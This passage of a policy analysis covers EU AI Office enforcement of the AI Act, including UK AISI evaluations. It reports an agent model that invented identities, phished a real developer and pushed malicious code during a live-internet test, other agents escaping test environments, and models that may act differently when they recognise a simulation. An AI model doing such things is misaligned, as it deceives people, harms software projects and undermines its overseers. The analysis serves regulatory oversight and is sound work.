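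As far as is publicly known, no provider has yet had to give the Commission access to a model under Article 92. Nobody knows how long a provider could delay access by objecting, or whether the Office could make good use of the model's weights if it got them.

The planned proceedings might not change this. A case about the escapes would probably depend on what the companies knew about the risks and how they secured their test environments. The evidence for that is in risk assessments, network logs and internal messages. The Office would need technical staff to read the logs, but it could win such a case, and the Commission could impose a fine, without either body running the models.

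### What the UK institute did in four days

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cyber evaluations on models with a live internet connection between 25 and 28 July and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to Wright. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by inventing identities, sending targeted phishing emails and pressing a developer to approve the change. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, although AISI was testing it without its built-in filters for cyber activity.

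AISI's security team noticed the traffic leaving its network and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute published a report on 4 August.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 14%. The counts of 17 and two actions don't show that Mythos 5 is eight times as likely to misbehave as Sol, because one run can contain several actions and Wright does not give the number of runs for each model. Testers need many runs to find behavior this infrequent. If an agent misbehaves in 8% of runs, a tester who does only ten has a 43% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

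Under Article 92, the AI Office could now get the same access by demanding a version without the cyber filters, though this would take longer. AISI relies on voluntary agreements with the companies, which can work faster and can cover models not yet on sale. For example, it tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, when the AI Office probably could not have insisted on access.

The test environment may be the bigger problem. The Office would need the interface for testing agents that Lot 6 of its tender is supposed to supply, and people watching the network whenever the tests ran. AISI is an experienced tester, but one of its agents still tried to deceive a real developer. If the same thing happened in a test run by the Commission, the Commission would have caused the kind of incident it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about. A simulated internet is safer, but a model may behave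 differently if it recognises the simulation. The Office should probably begin with simulations and connect agents to the real internet only once it has a security team that can stop them as quickly as AISI's did.

The UK's results are good enough to justify a request for information or an alert from the scientific panel, and they show the Office which behaviour to look for. But the Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious concern. A test by a foreign institute under a private agreement with the provider does not meet that condition, so the Office would have to repeat at least the decisive part. Repeating it would take much less work than designing a test from scratch, provided that AISI shared its transcripts and procedure. AISI might be reluctant to share them if doing so made companies less willing to give it models.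 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations.

In September leading laboratories pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The evaluators could then see models during development, when the Office has the fewest rights. The pledge doesn't by itself give the Office any access, and evaluators under contract with a company may not be free to talk to regulators. But they will probably produce written findings, and the Office can demand documents from a provider under Article 91 if it needs them to assess compliance. In its next round of requests, the Office could reasonably ask for everything the evaluators have written.

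### Dialogue first

Commission officials had announced a cautious start. Shortly before the powers took effect, one told Soares that the Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Virkkunen defended this approach in Lisbon, saying that the first actions are always requests for information but that investigations are also possible. In October, according to Arab48, she said that the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems that get out of control and that its rules covered a model's whole life cycle. She added that the Commission was guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow for it.

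Critics thought this too slow. Axel Voss, the German MEP who had complained about the Office's staffing in 2024, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast developments. His criticism carries some weight because he belongs to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party. The New York Times concluded in September, after more than 20 interviews, that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement and that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needed. Uuk summarises both reports.

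An open letter to the EU's heads of government went further in November. Its signatories, including Stuart Russell and the think tanks The Future Society and Pour Demain, want the Commission to follow its requests with every later step in the Act, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for instance about computing power and evaluation results.

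In a report that Christoph cited in May, Pour Demain found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The 160 in the July appeal probably comes from this report. The recommendation covers all supervision, so the figure may well include the lawyers in the Regulation and Compliance unit.

For the escapes, the Commission's decision to request information before evaluating models is reasonable. The facts are in the companies' records, and running the models again would not reveal how many agents got out in July. The August requests may also give the Office legal grounds for an evaluation if the answers are insufficient. The approach is less convincing for claims about what a model can do. The Act lets the Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks without waiting for a reply. A small test of one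 released model would have checked a provider's claim and given officials practice with the procedure. The most likely reason for not starting one is that the same few specialists have to read the replies, although the Commission has not said so.

Virkkunen sees a danger in relying on the companies. She told dpa that some of them are under competitive pressure and might release products they have not tested enough. She also suggested that warnings about AI wiping out humanity could partly be marketing, and said that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The AI Office could use its own test results to judge whether such warnings are justified.

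### Pressure from Washington

The Commission decides on fines, so enforcement also depends on politics. Shortly before its AI Act powers began, it announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Soares reported that President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". OpenAI and Anthropic are also American, and Bloomberg expects formal investigations to increase the tension.

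No public evidence shows that American pressure has delayed any action against either company. Bloomberg gives no reason why the proceedings might slip to January. But the New York Times reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not yet decided whether to increase regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm, and that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. A commissioner who worries about retaliation will probably want stronger evidence before approving a case, which gives the Office another reason to produce its own.

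The Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, the EU is now renewing its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping that a weakened Trump will make one more likely. Virkkunen is pursuing the agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. She noted in Lisbon that several US states are investigating, which should make it harder to portray a European case as an attack on American companies.
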